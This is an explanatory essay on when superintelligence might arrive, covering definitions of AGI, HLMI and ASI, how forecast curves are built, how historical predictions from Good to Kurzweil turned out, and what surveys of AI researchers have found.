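# When superintelligence might arrive, and why many expect it this century

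## What would count as superintelligence, and what does "by the end of the century" claim?

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would be much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, points out that many of the largest AI organisations aim to reach the stage before it, AI of roughly human ability across cognitive tasks, within the next decade. Expectations about when superintelligence might follow run from the next few years to some time after 2100, or never, though people who disagree about the date are often predicting different events. The date determines how long people have to prepare for a safe arrival.

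### Superintelligence and the milestones below it

The work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom is a common starting point. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include dealing with other people and making wise judgements as well as creative work in science. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and what it is made of, which could be a computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community. They manage things no single person can, but they are not intellects, and at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time, they are far worse than one human brain.

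Bostrom's 2014 book changed the definition to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", which Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. This is slightly looser because it no longer mentions the best brains. Greatly exceeding an ordinary person at physics is much easier than greatly exceeding the best physicists, so a forecaster using the 1998 definition should, if anything, give a later date.

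Genewein and colleagues set an even higher bar than Bostrom, requiring an ASI to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts. They imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the technology at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, which keeps raising the standard for "better than humans". In the extreme case, humans could match any machine by first building a superintelligence and then using it.

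Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the lower milestone, is AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work. Definitions differ on which humans and how much of the work. Genewein and colleagues mean the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, sets a much higher bar in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its AGI must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. An AI could meet the first of these definitions years before it met the last.

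Surveys of AI researchers mostly avoid the term AGI and ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has two meanings. Müller and Bostrom defined it for their poll as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later admitted that they should have said whether "most" referred to the list of professions or to the jobs that most people do, and one expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used a much stronger definition, that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The two definitions are easy to confuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND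 drafted largely by language models, attributes the older, weaker wording to the later survey.

Grace and colleagues also asked about the full automation of labour, which they defined as the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both milestones, they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to leave out tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. As defined, the two milestones are nearly the same event, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks.

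Neither is the same as superintelligence. The survey definitions cover physical work as well as thinking, and the machines have to be cheap. A superintelligence that was very expensive to run and had no robots to direct would meet Bostrom's definition without replacing plumbers. Conversely, machines slightly better than human workers at everything, and cheaper, would in principle count as HLMI in the later sense without being *much* better than the best humans at anything.

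### Why the threshold is in dispute

Existing AI systems exceed human ability at some tasks and fall well short of it at others. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They also list attempts to refute a well-known conjecture about how hard some computing problems are, but call these only candidate refutations. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told NDTV in October 2026 that in mathematics such systems are "already in many ways superintelligent", but that their abilities are "spiky" and they can still fall short on common sense.

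Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure this unevenness. They used a standard psychological model of human cognition to split general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapted tests designed for people. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%, where 100% would meet their definition of AGI. It did well on tests that drew on knowledge and very badly at storing long-term memories. Stronger models have come out since, so the figure is out of date, but any average like this will hide a weakness that matters a great deal for actual work.

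*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that whoever claims AGI on the basis of performance usually picks the tasks, and can widen or narrow the set after seeing the results. It also acknowledges that if a system does expert-grade work across a wide range of paid jobs, insisting on some further ingredient of "generality" can look like a metaphysical objection to an obvious fact.

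The words "virtually all" in the definition of superintelligence settle most of today's cases. They exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which are superhuman at Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins but can do nothing else, as well as a brilliant mathematician with poor common sense. It will be harder to agree on whether a system qualifies if its remaining failures become few and obscure. Because progress is uneven, the date also depends on the skills that develop most slowly. By the time a system's weakest abilities reach the human median, its strongest may be far beyond any human, in which case AGI and superintelligence could arrive closer together than their definitions suggest.

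### A timeline is a curve

AI forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date when some defined level of AI arrives. A single year leaves out most of that information. Forecasters usually draw the distribution as a cumulative curve, which shows the chance that AI has reached that level by each year. The curve can never fall, but it need not reach 100%, because AI may never reach that level.

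Survey researchers have to construct such curves from a few answers. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, half the respondents gave the probability of arrival within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Both steps call for judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. For example, Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, which always climb to 100% eventually and so leave no room for a chance that arrival never happens. Müller and Bostrom offered their respondents a "never" box, but left those answers out of their averages.

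An invented example shows how much one curve can hold. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 spreads her probability for superintelligence like this:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031–2035 | 17% | 27% |
| 2036–2040 | 13% | 40% |
| 2041–2045 | 10% | 50% |
| 2046–2060 | 18% | 68% |
| 2061–2080 | 14% | 82% |
| 2081–2100 | 8% | 90% |
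| After 2100, or never | 10% | |

Her most likely time (the mode) is the early 2030s, when the chance per year is highest. She gives even odds of superintelligence by the end of 2045, her median date, and 90% odds by the end of 2100. These figures all describe the same forecast, so a journalist could accurately report either that she thinks the early 2030s most likely or that she sees a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence won't arrive this century.

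The mode comes before the median because the distribution is lopsided. Superintelligence cannot arrive before today, but it can arrive arbitrarily late. The mean is a poor summary for the same reason. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000, and they point out that a few very late answers push the average later, while no answer can be early enough to offset them. If "never" has any probability at all, the mean date is undefined. For these reasons, people usually quote the median.

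The table also shows how the forecast should change as time passes. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2045, the 50 percentage points she gave to arrival by then are ruled out, and 40 of the remaining 50 lie between 2046 and 2100. Without other evidence, she should then give an 80% chance to arrival in the rest of the century. In practice, she would learn much more over those nineteen years and might revise the whole forecast.

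### The century claim

The twenty-first century ends on 31 December 2100, so the claim that superintelligence will probably arrive this century means that a system meeting Bostrom's 1998 definition has a more than 50% chance of existing by then. Equivalently, the curve's median date is 2100 or earlier.

That claim is weaker than it may sound. Someone who accepts it might give superintelligence a 55% chance of arriving by the end of the century, which leaves a 45% chance that it doesn't. If it didn't arrive, that would count much more heavily against people who had said 95% than against someone who had said 55%.

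Expecting superintelligence by 2100 also doesn't require expecting it in the next decade. A forecaster could consistently give it a 3% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 60% chance by 2100. But anyone who gives more than even odds by 2035 must also give more than even odds by 2100, because the later deadline includes the earlier one. Good evidence for an early arrival therefore supports the century claim, while a missed early date does little to weaken a case that didn't rely on it.

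Whether superintelligence will arrive and whether its arrival would be a catastrophe are separate questions. Müller and Bostrom asked about the outcome separately, with answers from "extremely good" to "existential catastrophe", meaning an outcome as bad as human extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people alive today might gain so much from superintelligence that even a high risk of disaster could be worth accepting, which makes sense only if arrival and disaster are treated separately. If there is a 60% chance of arrival by 2100 and a 20% chance of catastrophe given arrival, the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence that arrives by 2100 is 12%.

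A forecast of AGI by 2100 does not by itself establish the century claim, because superintelligence must also arrive by then, whether through a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability (an "intelligence explosion") or more slowly. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance by 2100, and superintelligence a 60% chance of following by then if AGI arrives, gives superintelligence a 48% chance overall, just below the 50% threshold.

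### Conditions, and the dates of other things

Many published forecasts are conditional. Müller and Bostrom, and later Grace and colleagues in their HLMI question, told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". Grace and colleagues did not repeat the instruction before their question on full automation of labour. An unconditional forecast must also include the cases where science is disrupted. If a forecaster gives 70% by 2100 without major disruption and 20% with it, and thinks such disruption has a one-in-five chance, her overall forecast is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%, or 60%.

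It is unclear whether a deliberate slowdown of AI counts as a disruption of this kind. A world war clearly would, but a treaty that paused the largest AI projects and left the rest of science alone might not. Two respondents with identical views could therefore answer differently depending on whether they counted such a treaty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that his timelines lengthen if companies or governments act together to limit the pace. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a timeline would change under different policies, because decision-makers can learn little from a bare probability about the effects of their own choices.

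The Forecasting Research Institute instead conditions on arrival itself. It asks for the chance that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year in which they will agree, if they do. The second answer leaves out futures in which they don't agree before 2100. If a forecaster gives 60% to arrival before 2100 and names 2060 as her median year if it happens, her chance of arrival by 2060 is about 30%. Quoting 2060 as her even-odds date would make her sound much more confident than she is.

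Even with the definition and the conditions fixed, a capability and its consequences arrive at different times. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is used in widespread products and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, so the delay with electrification is a poor guide to how long the delay with AI will be.

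Mowshowitz adds a date that matters more for safety, the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. He expects humans to lose control gradually, with no single moment when someone hands it over. Bostrom likewise doubts there will be a single moment of launch, and he treats reaching a capability and fully deploying it as separate steps, with room for a pause between them. The point of no return could come before any visible effects on the economy, and perhaps before superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues warn that even systems short of AGI could be dangerous in cyberattacks, biology or persuasion.

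## How have earlier predictions of superhuman machines turned out?

People have been publishing dates for human-level and superhuman machines since the early years of computing. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) begins with the mathematician Alan Turing, who estimated in 1950 that by 2000 machines would pass for human in typed conversation about 30% of the time. Several later predicted dates have passed without a superintelligence. Forecasters chose those dates for quite different reasons, some of which have held up better than the dates themselves.

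### Good and the end of the twentieth century

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing, made the prediction most like today's claim that superintelligence will arrive this century. He thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). He meant a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is at least as demanding as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The century ended in 2000 without such a machine.

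In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already guessed an earlier date, 1978, "for what it is worth". He estimated the cost of the machine from the size of the brain, which he put at about ten billion neurons in the cortex, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches that receive signals). He thought this might overstate the cost, because future electronic components would run about a million times as fast as a neuron.

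He also argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and only the last million of those years were spent in human form. He expected a machine with a baby's intelligence to cost many times more than the lizard machine, and one with the infant Newton's intelligence to cost only a little more than that. People could then educate the Newton machine and ask it to design a better one.

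Neither argument gives a date. Counting neurons helps estimate the cost of the hardware, and the lizard argument ranks the difficulties, but the 1978 date depended on how soon anyone would learn to build even a machine with a lizard's intelligence. Good had little more to go on than his expectation that AI work would grow exponentially for about the next eight years. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, accepted that the designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. He offered a theory adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons work together in assemblies, but he had no good way to tell whether gaining the missing understanding would take ten years or a hundred.

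The hardware was also late. Bostrom later estimated that human-level AI would need between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. A supercomputer the US Department of Energy ordered for 2000 was to perform 10¹³, a tenth of the lower figure, and AI researchers had far less. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Bostrom quotes, explained that funding had fallen as fast as computing became cheaper. Leading AI projects used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, so their computing speed stayed at around a million instructions per second for decades, which he compared to an insect's brain.

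Good was right about the kind of machine, however. He expected "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks running on many processors at once. In 1962 he had also written that if machine intelligence hit a ceiling, people would get machines that could retrieve information, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, mostly without the inspiration of a gifted human. That is a fair description of the chatbots of the early 2020s. Good thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers.

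Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. By 1985, they were not. Simon had helped to write some of the first programs that proved theorems in logic, and he expected that kind of success to extend to other work. His prediction covered manual jobs, so it was closer to the full automation of labour than to superintelligence.

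### Dates from computing power

Moravec tried to measure the brain's computing power instead of guessing it. He compared the retina's work with the computing that robot vision needs to pick out edges in an image, worked out how much each neuron contributed, and scaled up to the whole brain, which gave 10¹⁴ operations per second. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines with that much power in the 2020s. Consumer graphics cards reached roughly that speed in the early 2020s.

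Bostrom used Moravec's figure as his lower bound. For the upper bound, he assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron. With 10¹¹ neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, that would take roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹². If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to ten more years for leading AI laboratories to get computers that fast.

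For the software, Bostrom proposed copying the brain's learning rules and its initial structure. Experiments suggested that the structure might be fairly simple, since one area of the cortex can often take over another's job. In newborn ferrets, for example, researchers rerouted visual signals to the hearing area, which then became sensitive to visual features. Bostrom made what he called a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough to do this by about 2012. He expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be short, which completed his case for superintelligence by about 2033.

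The hardware dates were good. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower bound by October 2005, and the supercomputer Summit passed the upper bound in 2018. The software forecast was much less accurate. Bostrom reported in 2005 that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and by 2012 neuroscientists had not shown how to build it. He correctly expected machines to learn much of what they know, but he doubted backpropagation, a method that trains a neural network by tracing its errors back through the connections, because he thought it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train the largest models.

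Armstrong and Sotala cite Bostrom's paper as an example of "Moore's law hence AI" reasoning, in which AI arrives once computers match some property of the brain. They argue that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", or progress that comes from enough work and money, but poor at predicting insight. Mathematicians, for instance, rarely say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem from the nineteenth century. A hardware trend can show when AI will arrive only if no new insight is needed, or if the insights come in time. The objection is strong, although Bostrom had at least noticed the problem and offered a guess to address it.

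The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge also based his prediction on hardware. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Someone had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year prediction for three decades, so he added fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His prediction covered more than ASI, since in *Technological Singularity*, another version of the essay, he also included people made superhumanly intelligent by biology or very close links to computers.

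Armstrong and Sotala quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* gives about 2045 as his date for the "singularity", a period of change too fast and deep for people today to foresee. He argued that computing power had grown exponentially through several technologies, from relays to integrated circuits, and would keep growing until the combined power of computers exceeded that of all human brains. He expected superhuman AI to arrive at around the same time. He published the 2045 date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

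Other predictions from this period were deliberately loose. In his 2003 article *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom said only that human-level machine intelligence might well appear within half a century. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that there was a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. They avoided detailed stories about the future because a story with many probable steps can still be improbable as a whole. Hardly any outcome could prove such cautious predictions wrong, because even if human-level AI had not arrived by 2100, there might have been a substantial chance of it.

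| Prediction | Event | Date | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Machines that design better machines | 1978 | Failed |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any human work | 1985 | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By the end of 2000 | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open, with four years left |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap hardware to match the brain | 2020s | Met, on his own estimate of the brain |
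| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence | By about 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Open; may prove late |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | About 2045 | Open; no longer looks extreme |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | Human-level AI | Before 2100 | Open |

Kurzweil's 2029 date may prove late because chatbots can already pass for human in short conversations, though a longer test with expert judges would be much harder. His 2045 date once seemed far too early to many people, but large AI companies now aim for AGI within a decade. Bostrom explained in 2008 that he had set out "the case" for superintelligence by 2033 without endorsing that date, and that he thought the chance of its arriving by then was less than 50%.

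### What a larger collection shows

Famous predictions are a poor sample because people remember the boldest. Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had assembled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 included a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the author gave a range, or the year by which the author put the chance at 50% if there was one. If someone had dated only a weaker AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged, so the results mix several milestones.

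The predicted dates for AI varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. They also clustered 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, a range that included 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert and 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert. The two groups' predictions were so similar that Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing.

That conclusion no longer holds because it relied on wrong labels, according to a correction in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, a post by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting. The sorting had lumped together experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who listened to experts, which made the comparison close to random. When AI Impacts instead plotted AI researchers, AGI researchers, futurists and others separately, the groups looked fairly different. This shows that the experts didn't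 all predict like everyone else, but it doesn't show that they were accurate.

The predictions still cluster after the correction, because the clustering doesn't depend on who counted as an expert. Across both groups, 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36%, were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead. One cynical explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check the prediction during their career. Armstrong and Sotala call the pattern only weak evidence that experts prefer this range. Most predictions fell outside it, and some people may have had good reasons for choosing a date about twenty years away.

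Another suspicion is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which counts against the strict version of the law. A looser version is that people place AI somewhere within their own lifetimes. If that were true, older people should predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a reanalysis of the same collection, found almost no correlation between age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017). Many predictions do fall within the predictor's lifetime, but a habit of saying "twenty years" would produce that result for anyone under about sixty.

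Public predictions also seem to be earlier than researchers' opinions as a whole. In the same reanalysis, AI Impacts found that people making public statements gave earlier dates than similar people answering surveys. The six predictions from before 1980 probably put the date even fewer years ahead. The 63 colleagues whom the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s were less optimistic than those six. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that they were not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys, though Michie apparently offered no options between twenty and fifty years, which makes his results harder to compare. The popular belief that the whole field promised thinking machines by the 1980s comes from a few vocal people.

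### How much the failures should count

Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, partly to examine the common argument that because people have repeatedly overhyped AI, we should discount what they say about it now. The argument has some merit. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests that AI experts probably expect human-level AI too soon, perhaps by decades, because people who think it is close are more likely to spend their careers on AI. Armstrong and Sotala add that experts do best when they get quick feedback on their guesses, and people who forecast the arrival of AI get almost none.

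But the list of failures is biased toward predictions with short deadlines, because a prediction can't miss its date until that date has passed, and a prediction that AI is impossible has no date to miss. Of the 95 dated predictions, only 15 had failed by 2012, and seven named dates after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala found that the failed predictions looked much like the rest. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because any prediction that had already failed must have had a fairly short deadline. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found it hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts in general, not just those about AI, since many were too vague to score and few came with probabilities.

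As an invented example, suppose that in 1965 Good gave a 60% chance of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, a sceptic gave 5%, and a reader thought each equally likely to have the right view. When 2000 passed without the machine, she should have lowered her confidence in Good's view from 50% to about 30%. The failure counts against his timing much more than against the possibility of such a machine. Simon's failed prediction for 1985 wouldn't double this drop in confidence, because both men had underestimated the same missing insights.

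The failed predictions give more reason to doubt precise dates than distant deadlines. Good's guess of 1978 is already wrong by 48 years. If Kurzweil's 2045 were wrong by the same amount, the event would come in 2093, still within this century. But Good's error will keep growing until an ultraintelligent machine exists.

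## When do AI researchers expect superintelligence?

People who publish predictions unprompted tend to have something striking to say. Surveys reduce that problem because the organisers choose whom to ask, and most also ask for probabilities instead of a single year. But organisers rarely ask researchers when superintelligence will arrive. They usually ask when machines will match or outdo human workers and, separately, what would happen afterwards, so a reader has to combine two answers to get a date.

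### Polls that asked about superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom ran their poll in 2012 and 2013, before almost all of today's AI systems existed. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. The dates in the table are medians.

| Group | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI | 90% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 |
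| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 |

Here, HLMI has its weaker meaning of AI that can do most professions as well as a typical human. Attendees of the AGI conferences gave 42% of the replies and the earliest dates, which is unsurprising because people who think AGI is centuries away rarely attend such conferences. Without their replies, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI would have been close to 2050.

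Müller and Bostrom then asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Among the most-cited authors, they were 5% and 50%.

Multiplying the answers to the two questions gives a rough probability of superintelligence by about the end of the century. If HLMI has a 90% chance of existing by 2075, and superintelligence has a 75% chance of following within 30 years, the chance of superintelligence by 2105 is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68%. For the most-cited authors, whose 90% date was 2070 and who gave a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, the result is 45% by 2100.

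These figures would be minimums for one person who held both views and thought the step from HLMI to superintelligence would take equally long whenever HLMI arrived. If HLMI arrived in 2045, superintelligence would have sixty years to follow by 2105, and it could still follow by then if HLMI arrived in 2080. But the medians may not match any one person's views. Suppose three people give HLMI a 95%, 90% and 50% chance by 2075, and give superintelligence a 40%, 95% and 75% chance, respectively, of following within 30 years. The medians are again 90% and 75%, which multiply to 68%. But the individual results are 38%, 86% and 38%, so two of the three people think superintelligence probably won't arrive by 2105. The respondents also assumed that science would continue without major disruption, so the result is somewhat too high as an overall forecast.

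Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected to the mix of people in this poll. In 2016 he polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an honour for researchers with a long record in the field. He quoted Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Of 193 fellows, 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

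Etzioni added the last two groups together and wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that a researcher can expect superintelligence in more than 25 years and still worry about it, and that Bostrom's case for concern had never depended on an early date. Their reply is convincing, because someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to choose the same answer as someone who expected it in 2500. The share of fellows who expected it by 2100 could therefore be anywhere from 7.5% to 75%. The fellows agreed unanimously only that it would not come within ten years, and that judgement has held up.

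In October 2026, Cybernews, a technology news site, asked a similar question of 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. It described superintelligence as a system considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report in Romanian, 5.9% thought such a system already existed, 20.6% expected one in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years. As for AGI, 22.3% thought it already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years, although about half of all respondents thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough.

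The share choosing "more than 25 years" is much smaller than the 67.5% of AAAI fellows who chose it in 2016. Some of the difference probably comes from who was surveyed, since the fellows were senior researchers and Cybernews accepted anyone who had contributed to a preprint. Cybernews also had only 103 respondents, so its exact percentages mean little.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI venues four times. It uses the stronger definition of HLMI, under which machines must beat human workers at every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, and Grace and colleagues report those of 2022 and 2023. The fourth took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an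 article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the fourth survey's main dates.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In eight years, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving went from 45 years away to 18. Nearly all of the change came after 2022. The date moved by one year between the first two surveys, then by 13 years in about fourteen months. During those months, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and many researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI. The larger sample doesn't explain the shift. Grace and colleagues recruited from two conferences in 2022 and six venues in 2023, but authors from the new venues held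 much the same opinions as authors from the old ones.

It is harder to say what the respondents had learned, because their estimates for particular skills seem to have changed much less than their general impression of how far AI had to go. The survey also asked about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that could pass for a Taylor Swift hit. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both years, the even-odds date moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, which limited how far their dates could move, but the change was also much smaller in proportion than the one for HLMI. Of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 surveys, 15 had later dates than they did then.

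The dates also change little when the definition does. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2019, and 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted took part. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues changed the definition of HLMI, which means much of their data isn't directly comparable. Their definition required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is much easier than beating all workers at everything. Their respondents gave even odds of reaching this by 2060, the same year the 2022 respondents gave for the harder milestone.

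### How three answers become a curve

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve, to each respondent's three answers. They adjusted the curve's two parameters, shape and scale, to match the answers as closely as possible. They then averaged the curves by taking the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year. The even-odds date is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%.

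That year usually differs from the average of the respondents' own even-odds dates. Suppose one researcher gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2060, and another gives 10% by 2050, 50% by 2100 and 90% by 2200. The first researcher's fitted curve gives about an 86% chance of arrival by 2055, and the second's gives about 14%. The averaged curve therefore reaches 50% in 2055, even though the average of their even-odds dates is 2070 and neither researcher thinks the chance by 2055 is close to 50%.

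The real respondents disagreed at least as widely. The statistical uncertainty around the average was smaller in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues explain that this was because the survey had more respondents, which made the estimate of the average more precise, and not because opinions had converged.

Some of the later dates depend heavily on the choice of curve. Respondents who gave probabilities for set periods usually looked no more than 50 years ahead, but in 2023 the even-odds date for full automation was 93 years ahead. For many of those respondents, the rest of the curve came from the gamma formula. A different family of curves could fit the same three answers just as well and give quite a different date.

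Adamczewski therefore recommends that people stop summarising the surveys with a single year. He suggests saying, based on the 2023 answers, that researchers think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but likely (80%) by 2103. This shows the researchers' uncertainty much better than "2047" does, and it covers both tasks and occupations.

### How the wording changes the date

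AI researchers' forecasts depend on how the question is asked, which suggests that their views are not settled. In 2023, researchers who were asked for the year when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach a given probability put the date for a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who were asked for the probability of HLMI by a given year put it 34 years away. Asking for probabilities had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

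The published dates combine both versions of the question, so 2047 is partly a compromise between them. Nobody has a good reason to prefer either version. People asked to name the year with a 10% chance may feel pushed to pick an early one, while people asked for the chance within 10 years may see a low percentage as the safe answer. The shift towards earlier dates is more robust than the dates themselves, because even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37.

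Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" has a much larger effect on the forecasts. The definitions of HLMI and full automation describe nearly the same event, yet respondents have put full automation 56 to 104 years later, so at least one set of answers must be wrong.

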